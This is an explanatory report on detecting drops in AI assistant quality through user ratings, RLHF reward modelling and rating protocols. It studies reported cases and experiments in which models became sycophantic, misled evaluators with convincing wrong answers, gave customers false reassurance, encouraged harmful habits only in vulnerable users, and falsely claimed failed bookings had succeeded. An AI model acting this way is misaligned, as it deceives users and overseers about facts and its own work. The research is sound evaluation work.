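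Laurenzo's analysis was more useful than a low score would have been because it described a specific change in behavior that engineers could look for. But it did not identify the cause, and an assistant that edits sooner is not necessarily worse. Anthropic mainly credited the discovery of the faults to people who had sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

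Testers outside the company had little chance of confirming the third fault while it lasted. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. The smallest statistically significant change in score is about 13.8 percentage points for one day's tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks, and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. The word limits lasted about four days, or 200 tasks. The threshold for that many tasks would be roughly 7 points, so a drop of 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

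A small fall in scores can be hard to interpret. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), another daily test, gives leading models about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying a bird or reading a transit map. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on July 27, 2026 than on July 26, and on July 29 the company announced that it had changed the model. But during two weeks in August, all the models' scores fluctuated from day to day without any trend, so the July dip may have been the same kind of fluctuation. The test also marks a correct answer as failed if the model adds an explanation that the prompt ruled out, so a model that became chattier would score lower even if its answers were just as accurate.

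### The Gemini poll, November 2026

Users have complained about Google's Gemini, but no fault has been confirmed. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026), published on November 3, gives the results of a poll that asked readers of the technology site Android Authority whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were yes, just under 20% were no, 14.6% were unsure, and the remaining 5.6% came from readers who did not use Gemini.

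More than 700 voters shared the complaint, so it was not confined to a few people. But readers chose whether to vote, so a poll like this can't show what proportion of Gemini's users agree. About three people answered "worse" for every one who answered "no". The same result could come from a readership in which people who had noticed no decline outnumbered unhappy ones three to one, if the unhappy ones were nine times as likely to vote.

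The invitation to vote may have attracted unhappy readers, because it appeared in Walker's *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (2026), which called Gemini's performance as a voice assistant "horrendous". The options were also lopsided. The four published answers account for all the votes, so a reader who thought Gemini had improved could only choose "no".

The question asked people to remember how good Gemini had been months earlier, which would have been hard even for a random sample of users. Their standards may also have risen since then, as Arena voters' standards seem to have. Asking the same people to rate Gemini every month would have avoided the reliance on memory, but changing standards could still have affected the ratings.

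Some of the voters may have been right that Gemini had got worse for them, even if every model was as good as before. On October 9, five days before the poll opened, Google had restricted its cheaper plans. Walker's *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (2026) reports that people who paid $4.99 a month lost access to the more powerful Pro models, and people who paid nothing lost access to the newer models. The published results do not separate these users from subscribers to the more expensive plans, who kept their access.

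*Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google had defended the performance of its new flagship model, Gemini 4, before the poll began. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published an investigation into the wider complaints. The poll could therefore reflect a fault that Google has not found or disclosed, the change to its plans, rising standards, or a mix of these.

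### Ratings and written reports compared

The table shows how each signal behaved in the five cases. A dash means that no result is public.

| Case | Average ratings | Written complaints and reports | Impressions of experts or staff | Retention | Automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Favorable before release | Backlash within days | Some testers felt it was off | Reportedly higher | Looked good, but did not cover sycophancy |
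| Claude, 2025 | Monthly share about the same in August and October, lower in September | Sharp rise on August 29, and helped isolate the bugs | – | – | Missed the faults |
| Codex, 2025 | – | Rose from mid-September and led to several small faults | Staff noticed nothing at first | Gave some support to the hardware finding | Found small faults once engineers knew where to look |
| Claude Code, 2026 | – | Hard to tell from normal variation at first, then led to the faults | Staff did not reproduce the faults at first | Some users said they had cancelled | Showed a slight loss from the first change; a wider set later showed a 3% drop from the third |
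| Gemini, 2026 | – | Over 60% of voters said "worse" | – | – | – |

Users noticed these faults, but that does not mean average ratings fell. For GPT-4o, the ratings collected before release favored the update that made the model worse. No ratings are public for Codex or Claude Code, so we do not know whether they fell or by how much. These cases are therefore not evidence that satisfaction scores detect degradation, though they also do not show that scores missed it every time.

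Written reports can reveal a fault that is too rare to noticeably change average ratings, such as the bug that made Codex switch languages. If users normally approve of 90% of sessions and everyone who encounters the bug disapproves, approval would fall by less than a quarter of a percentage point, because the bug affects at most 0.25% of sessions. A developer would need about 280,000 ratings from before the bug and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. But one report containing an English answer that ends in Korean is enough for an engineer to start looking for the cause.

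A report is most useful when it includes details an engineer can act on, such as the prompt, the answer, the time and the software version. A thumbs-down alone only adds to a count, but a rating linked to its conversation can lead an engineer to the fault. Anthropic accepts reports through the thumbs-down button in its apps and through a command in Claude Code.

Written reports are much worse at showing how common a fault is. The number of complaints depends on how many people use the product, how easy it is to complain and whether the subject is in the news. Users who have read that an assistant is getting worse may blame a decline for an ordinary mistake they would otherwise have ignored. Users can also report a real problem but mistake its cause, as Claude's users did when they suspected deliberate throttling.

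Retention is just as ambiguous on its own. People may return more often to an assistant that flatters them, or keep using a worse product because their work depends on it. The Codex team compared retention among users whose requests had run on different hardware, which helped them identify which machines to remove. They could not have done this with an overall retention figure.

### Drops that nobody reported

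We know about these cases because people noticed something wrong and complained until a company or a journalist responded. If an update made answers worse and nobody noticed, there would be no public case to study. A list of known incidents therefore makes users look better at detecting drops in quality than they are.

The Claude routing bug nearly went unnoticed. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints did not rise sharply until August 29, when the change in traffic began pushing that share towards a peak of 16%. Without that change, the bug might have continued for months. The word limits in Claude Code might also have stayed in place if complaints about other faults had not prompted Anthropic to run more tests.

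The confirmed faults also all had effects that users could see. The models flattered people, inserted foreign characters, lost track of tasks or wrote code that failed. Programmers are especially well placed to notice a decline because faulty code often stops a program from working. None of the cases involved an assistant that simply began to make more false statements in the same confident tone. Such drops may be rare, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that users would often miss them.

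Faults are even easier to miss when nobody is reading the answers. A Claude Code user quoted in InfoQ (2026) said that drops in quality are obvious when a person is working with the tool and can correct it, but worried about automated workflows. A company that has an assistant sort thousands of invoices overnight may not look at any individual answer, so nobody would give a bad one a thumbs-down.

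False alarms are probably missing from the public record too. A company that investigates complaints and finds nothing has little reason to publish a long account, and OpenAI's report on Codex is unusual in listing suspected causes that turned out to be harmless. We can't calculate how often users catch a real decline without counting the silent drops, or how often a wave of complaints is justified without counting the false alarms. To work out either figure, a company would have to check every update against a separate measure of quality and publish all the results, including those for updates that drew no complaints.

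## What happens when models are trained on these ratings?

Training a model on ratings changes its answers in whatever ways raise those ratings. Experiments have shown that this can make the model more accurate when raters reward accuracy, but more confident and less accurate when they miss errors and like confident wording. In the second case, the same raters will still prefer the trained model.

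### How choices become a reward

Training on ratings, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually starts with a reward model that the developer fits to preference judgments. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena uses for its rankings, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

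If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so accuracy affects the scores only if it affects what people choose.

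The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*βr*)

Here *β* (beta) is the training pressure, which is how strongly training favors high scores over staying close to the original model. With a *β* of 3, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's likelihood relative to the other by about 20. A developer can also apply pressure without changing the assistant by using best-of-*n* sampling, in which the assistant writes several answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

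### Random and systematic error

Random mistakes by raters make training less efficient but do not change which answers it favors. Suppose people pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If a fifth of them start clicking at random, the better answer still wins 74% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores, measured as the log-odds of the better one winning, shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but the developer can still measure it precisely with enough comparisons.

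*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the effect of random error on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters took the place of human raters, and much smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 of its choices. In some runs, added randomness reversed 33.6% of the choices. The benefit of more data followed a similar curve with and without the reversals. However, these errors were fairly harmless because a choice was most likely to be reversed when the two answers had similar scores.

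Systematic errors push choices in the same direction, so more data cannot remove them. Suppose a model can give either a correct, cautious answer or a wrong, more confident one, and both are equally clear and relevant. As in the earlier example of biased comparisons, one rater in ten notices the error and picks the correct answer, while the rest pick the confident answer 70% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 63% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.53 points higher.

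If the original model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, training would change that share as follows.

| Training pressure (*β*) | Wrong answers, if raters notice 10% of errors | Wrong answers, if raters notice 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 12% |
| 3 | 55% | 4% |
| 5 | 78% | 1% |

The same procedure can nearly eliminate an error or make it the usual answer. In this example, the outcome depends on whether raters notice more than about 29% of errors.

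Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behavior more common if answers with that behavior have a higher average exp(*βr*) than answers without it. Under light pressure, only the average scores matter. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, so a behavior can become more common even if its average score is lower.

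The size of the effect also depends on how often the original model shows the behavior. If the model in the example had given the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, a pressure of 5 would have raised that to just 1.4%. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false belief higher than correcting it, and that this changed the trained model's behavior in every setup they tried.

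One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. The developer must already know which behavior to discourage and be able to recognize it, which is difficult for factual errors that nobody has noticed.

### Could raters' working conditions bias the reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, may be another source of systematic error, because it may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but gives no direct evidence that stress has changed anyone's preference judgments. Most of the evidence it cites about distress comes from content moderation, a related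 but different job.

In their calculation, even a modest effect of stress could matter. If raters made 20% of judgments under stress, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer, that answer would win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. The reward model would then score it 0.12 points higher. At a training pressure of 5, this would raise its frequency from 20% to 31%.

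Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' preferences shift during a session or as they see more distressing material. Doing so would require records that AI companies rarely publish. Outsiders could test whether models are unusually validating toward distressed users but not in response to neutral questions. But a company might have made its model supportive on purpose, so that pattern alone would not show that stressed raters were the cause.

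Inconsistent ratings can lean in one direction, as they did in PluriHarms, though not necessarily because of stress. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging ratings works when raters understand the question the same way, have stable views and can express them through the rating form. They think many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers meet these conditions.

### Too much pressure on a learned reward

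A reward model trained on perfectly consistent choices is still imperfect, because it has to generalize from a limited number of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers optimize an AI's answers too strongly for such a model's scores. They used a large "gold" reward model to represent people's true preferences. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs.

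They then used the small reward models either to train an assistant or to select the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the pressure increased, the gold score at first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the change in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* is *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed a similar curve but declined more slowly.

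Random error alone would probably not have caused the fall in quality. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent error, both following bell curves, selecting answers with higher scores would always improve quality. If quality and error varied equally, half of the gain in score would be a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so the reward model's errors must have followed some other pattern, such as larger errors for unusual answers.

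A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have missed the decline, but could have detected it with new ratings from the gold model. So in practice, asking people to rate the trained model's answers can expose some failures that the reward model's score doesn't reflect, but only if the raters can see what is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether they can, because it had no human raters.

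More data helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The newer experiment by Aouad and colleagues suggests that further improvement is very slow. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

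*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar decline in methods that train an assistant directly on preference judgments, without a reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

### Do people accept more wrong answers?

Training can also affect how well people judge the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. Neither group knew which version of the model had written an answer.

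| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

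The models' accuracy barely improved. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so they do not simply reflect a change in which questions the model could answer. When evaluators judged outputs from the model trained with the first reward model, they chose the wrong one of two options 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

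The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the training. The code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text.

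Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer assistant that could process it, and asked the assistant to reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

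They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new answers. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because real raters cannot check everything either. Wen and colleagues did show that people can become worse at judging answers after a model trains on a poor reward. But their experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens when a developer gives the model and the reward model the information they need.

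### Training on user satisfaction

Users often lack the information they need to give an accurate rating. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that had more information about the products than its customers, who could see only the prices. The paper compared a small Llama model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model told customers that a product had the feature they wanted.

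| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less likely to report the facts, rather than worse at identifying them. The task rewarded false reassurance unusually strongly because customers could not check the feature when they gave their ratings.

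A model can also learn to behave badly only with users who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. A random sample of 50 conversations would have had more than a one-in-three chance of including none with these vulnerable users.

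Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. The experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but not how common it is, because other AI models played the users and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers. Paid raters would probably be harder to target, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

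### Benefits and other training signals

Preference training can still make models better. It raised accuracy by 23 percentage points in the corrected reading experiment. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold scores improved at first and fell only after excessive optimization. Ratings also let developers train for qualities that automatic tests tend to miss, such as natural wording.

Developers now supplement ratings with rewards based on checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests or a computer accepts a proof. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgment, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But these rewards miss any error that isn't checked. Their original programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, and the model learned to write programs that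 passed those and failed others. Developers can fix that by adding tests, but a reward model trained to match raters' judgments is working as intended when it reproduces their bias.

Expert labels are another supplement, but they cost too much to collect for every training example. Developers can also have an AI model judge answers against written principles, which is cheaper but depends on the model detecting the problem.

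Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version using a set of written principles. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case. In a travel-booking task, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting.

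### Using the same rating to train and to test

Before training, a high rating is evidence of quality to the extent that good answers tend to get higher ratings than bad ones. Training makes highly rated answers more common, whether raters liked them for their accuracy or for something else. If the same ratings rise afterwards, training has achieved its target, but the rise is weaker evidence that accuracy improved.

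In the earlier example, a training pressure of 5 raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 78%. If the same kind of raters then compared the new model with the old one, they would prefer the new model about 58% of the time. The new model would look clearly better to the developer, even though it was wrong almost four times as often. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the GPT-4o update and to decide whether to release it, so the favorable test result was weaker evidence that the update was better.

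Keeping some ratings out of training helps detect only certain failures. New raters may spot nonsense that scores well because of a quirk in the reward model. But if training has made a model's errors harder for crowdworkers to notice, a new group of crowdworkers will probably miss them too.

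## Which rating methods detect a drop best?

Developers can make ratings more sensitive by changing what raters see and do. Raters who see two answers together don't need to keep a constant standard, and raters who are asked to mark errors read more closely. Planting flaws in the answers shows how much raters miss. These methods all take more work than a thumbs-up button, and none fixes every weakness.

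### Showing both versions together

In *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims compared a search engine for scientific papers with versions they had deliberately made worse. They looked at eight measures of how people used each version, including how many results people clicked, how often they reworded a search and how often they gave up on the results. With the number of searches in the experiment, none of the eight reliably showed which version was better.

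The researchers also merged the results of two versions into a single list, so that people's clicks showed which version's results they preferred. They tried two ways of merging, and both gave consistent and mostly statistically significant findings. The merged list works better because people only have to prefer one result to another, while the separate measures work only if people's overall behavior changes when the results get worse.

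A developer can't merge two written answers in this way, so the closest equivalent is to show both and ask which is better. Reading two answers takes the rater more effort than clicking a search result. The experiment also measured clicks rather than satisfaction. Raters can't tell whether a date is right just by reading the sentence it appears in, whereas people can often judge a paper's relevance from its title.

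Side-by-side comparison is most useful when raters' standards change or when many answers get the same score. Arena voters' preferences held steady in 2024 even as they rejected more answers, and a rater can prefer one of two answers that would both have got a five. But comparison still rewards flattery, because people who like being told they were right can pick the answer that does so. A single comparison also can't show how people will feel after a month of compliments.

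A version can also lose most of its comparisons because most of its answers have a slight flaw, so a developer who sees a lopsided result needs another way to judge how much worse the answers are.

### Rating against a reference

Audio engineers measure how much quality has dropped by having listeners compare a recording with a reference. In the degradation test from ITU-T P.800, an international standard for telephone speech, listeners hear a clean recording and then a processed copy. They score the copy from 5 (no audible degradation) to 1 (very annoying degradation).

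MUSHRA, another standard listening test, adds two checks. Listeners score several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 and can replay the original at any time. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and an "anchor", a copy without the high frequencies. A listener who marks down the hidden original is reacting to something other than sound quality, and one who gives the anchor a high score is missing obvious damage. These two recordings stay the same, which also makes scores from different sessions easier to compare.

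A developer could do the same with an answer that a specialist has verified, an unlabelled copy of that answer, and a deliberately bad answer. If people rated these answers again each month, they would also serve as frozen references.

The method suits recordings better than AI answers, though. A compressed recording should sound just like the original, so any audible difference is a fault, but two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common. Raters who score likeness to a reference may therefore penalize a good alternative. This may have happened to the eight AI systems that scored near the bottom of the scale in the study by Aledhari and colleagues. Someone also has to write and verify the references, so the method works for prepared prompts but not for new questions from users.

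Using the old version's answers as references would be cheaper. But raters might then mark down an improvement for being different, and they would have no reason to mark down an error that both versions made.

### Choosing the best and worst of several

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the two middle items. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this method with a nine-point scale. Crowdworkers used both to judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were.

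The researchers repeatedly split each method's judgments into random halves and checked how similarly the two halves ranked the terms. When each half had ten judgments per term, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale. Best-worst scaling needed only three judgments per term to reach 0.95.

The difference was much larger for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with the nine-point scale.

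Much of the saving could disappear with long AI answers. Each best-worst judgment means reading four items, so three judgments per term take 12 readings, compared with ten for the scale. The amount of reading hardly matters when each item is a single word, but reading is most of the work when each item is a 500-word answer. Larger sets are harder still. Steigerwald and Albrecht found that ranking eleven subject lines at once overwhelmed their assessors, so they had the assessors sort the lines into three categories first.

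Best-worst scaling makes most sense when a developer has several candidate versions to compare. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested how consistent the judgments were, not whether they were correct. Like any ranking, the method would miss a decline shared by every answer in a set, so each set should include an answer from a frozen version.

### Marking errors

A rater can give an overall score after a quick read, but has to look more closely to mark errors. Translation researchers have the most experience with marking errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), specialists mark each error in a translation, assign it to a category such as terminology or style, and grade its severity. A common formula subtracts five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

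In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler method called ESA. Raters mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type. They then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still visible.

The researchers used ESA and MQM to rate English-to-German translations by 12 machine systems and one human source, and compared the rankings with those from an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation. Both methods put 94.9% of the pairs of sources in the same order as the earlier evaluation. Scores given without marking errors matched that order less often. ESA took a typical rater 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM. It also didn't need MQM specialists, who earned twice as much per hour.

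Error marks can be inconsistent. When MQM raters went over the same translations again two months later, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped between the two rounds. Different raters also marked very different numbers of errors. The new MQM raters found an average of 0.53 errors per passage, while those in the earlier evaluation had found 3.37.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that raters and time matter. In the study, two new sets of raters scored English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Seven machine systems and one human source produced the translations. The last column of the table shows how many groups the ratings could separate these eight sources into. Sources in the same group do not differ significantly.

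| Raters and method | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage | Groups separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Native Russian speakers with tested English, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, a more detailed method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The first two groups used almost the same procedure, so most of the improvement probably came from better-qualified raters who took more time. Having three of the native speakers rate each passage instead of one made the scores steadier but still separated only six groups. The professional translators found 90% of the errors the WMT raters marked, while the WMT raters found only 21% of the errors the translators marked.

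Without an answer key, these results do not prove that the professionals' ranking was right. But the WMT ratings put seven of the eight systems in one group, and a developer comparing two similar versions needs raters who can make finer distinctions.

The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately, from 1 to 100, which showed differences that a single overall score would have hidden. The human translations and those by a system called Dubformer had almost the same average score, 83.94 and 83.87, but Dubformer was 2.8 points ahead on accuracy and the human translations were 3.0 points ahead on fluency.

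The extra care takes much more time. The professionals rated 3,976 passages, which would take about 420 hours at their median pace, compared with 38 hours at the WMT raters' pace. A second review adds more time, but *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that ratings improved when expert raters reviewed and revised existing error marks, whether from people or software.

The 2025 competition shows why the expense can be worthwhile. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but professional raters, most of them using ESA, placed it considerably lower than the best systems. A developer who relied on the automatic scores would therefore have chosen the wrong system.

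Error marking records only what raters recognize as errors. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues, who also marked errors, missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. Translators have the original text in front of them, but someone checking a chatbot's answer may have to find the sources first.

### Planting flaws

Planted flaws show how often raters miss errors, though they don't help raters notice them. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater scored both the original and the damaged translation.

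| Method | Original scored higher | Raters marked the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | 86% | 56% |
| MQM | 78% | 76% |

ESA raters can lower the score without marking the error, which explains the gap between their two figures. MQM raters can lower the score only by marking an error, yet they left about a quarter of these nonsense passages unmarked.

The 86% overstates how often ESA raters noticed the damage, because a rater who missed it could still have scored the original higher by chance. If ties were rare and raters who missed the damage favored each copy equally often, then raters noticed it in about 72% of cases. In half of the other 28%, the original would have scored higher by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

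Researchers also use deliberately damaged translations to screen out careless raters. In one procedure for crowdworkers, a batch of 100 translations includes ten that appear with a damaged copy and ten that appear twice unchanged. At least 40 other translations separate the two members of each pair. Workers pass if they score the damaged copies lower than the originals by clearly more than their scores vary between identical translations. The repeats matter because a worker who scores erratically will mark down some damaged copies by luck.

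This kind of damage has to be heavy. The procedure removes four words from a translation of 9 to 15 words. Passing such a test shows that a worker is paying attention, but the worker might still miss a wrong date or an invented court case. Strict screening can also leave a panel that is much more attentive than ordinary users. Such a panel is useful for finding faults but not for predicting how users will react.

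### A protocol for one release

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an assistant makes more factual errors than the current one. Before collecting ratings, the developer decides to stop the release if the share of answers with factual errors rises by at least five percentage points.

The developer keeps the current version unchanged, including its standing instructions, and draws 1,000 recent prompts at random. Both versions answer every prompt. Raters see the two answers side by side, unlabeled and in random order, and choose the better one. The answers have the same formatting and appear at the same speed. Each rater gets a random selection of prompts, so no group of raters or type of question can favor one version.

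The developer mixes in 200 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is a copy with a planted flaw, a single factual error such as a wrong dose or an invented source. A specialist checks that the original is correct and that the change makes it wrong. If the developer also uses planted flaws to screen out careless raters, those should be separate from these 200. Otherwise, raters who happened to catch these flaws would be more likely to stay, and the panel would look better at finding errors than it is.

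Another 200 pairs contain two answers from the old version to the same prompt, with one labelled in the records as coming from the new version. Each label should win about half the time. If one wins much more often, the procedure is biased toward it, for example because the page displays the two answers differently.

Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 70% of the pairs with a planted flaw. If those who missed the flaw were guessing, raters noticed 40% of the flaws and guessed right on half of the other 60%. Given the margin of error with 200 pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 53%.

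The developer can calculate the smallest decline that the study had an 80% chance of finding. With *n* comparisons and a detection rate of *d*, it is about 2.8 / (*d*√*n*). The decline here is the share of prompts on which the new answer is worse minus the share on which it is better.

| Comparisons | Raters notice every flaw | Raters notice 40% | Raters notice 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 22% | 89% |
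| 5,000 | 4.0% | 9.9% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 20% |

With 1,000 comparisons and a 40% detection rate, the study could reliably detect only declines of 22 points or more, which is more than four times the developer's limit. Ideally, the developer would run the planted pairs first and use the detection rate to decide how many comparisons to collect.

Finally, the developer gives both versions 2,000 questions with known answers. These questions may not resemble what users ask, so specialists should also check a sample of answers to users' real prompts.

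### Reading "no difference found"

Suppose the old version wins 510 of the 1,000 comparisons. This result can't rule out a decline several times the developer's limit, even though it is well within what chance would produce if the versions were equally good and might be reported as "no difference". The 95% confidence interval for the old version's win rate runs from about 48% to 54%. With a 40% detection rate, a win rate of 54% would mean that the new version was worse on about 20% of prompts, after subtracting those on which it was better. With a 27% detection rate, it would mean about 30%.

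Now suppose that, on the 2,000 questions with known answers, only the old version is right on 180 and only the new version is right on 60. Accuracy has fallen by six percentage points, far too much to be due to chance, so the developer should stop the release.

The two results are consistent. If accuracy on the real prompts also fell by six points and raters noticed 40% of errors, the old version should win 51.2% of comparisons, and it won 51%.

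The developer would need about 20,000 comparisons to detect a five-point decline with the same raters, but only about 4,900 if raters noticed 80% of the flaws. Doubling the share of flaws that raters notice cuts the number of comparisons needed to about a quarter, so hiring better raters or giving them more time would save money as long as each comparison cost less than four times as much.

The calculation assumes that the planted flaws are as easy to notice as the real ones. An average detection rate of 40% could mean that raters noticed 75% of the obvious flaws and 5% of the subtle ones, if there were equal numbers of each. If every answer from the new version contained a subtle error but no obvious ones, 1,000 comparisons would still have only about a one-in-three chance of revealing the decline. The developer should therefore plant several kinds of flaw and report a detection rate for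 each.

One kind should be flattery. The developer could pair an answer that corrects a user's false belief with one that endorses the belief. If raters chose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, more comparisons would not help, and the developer would have to check separately whether the assistant corrects false beliefs.

Even a well-run comparison of each release with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If each of ten releases made answers worse on another 3% of prompts, a study of this size would probably miss every one of these drops. Comparing the tenth release with a version saved before the first would measure the combined decline, which could reach 30% of prompts. A study with 1,000 comparisons could detect a decline that large even if raters noticed only 40% of the flaws.
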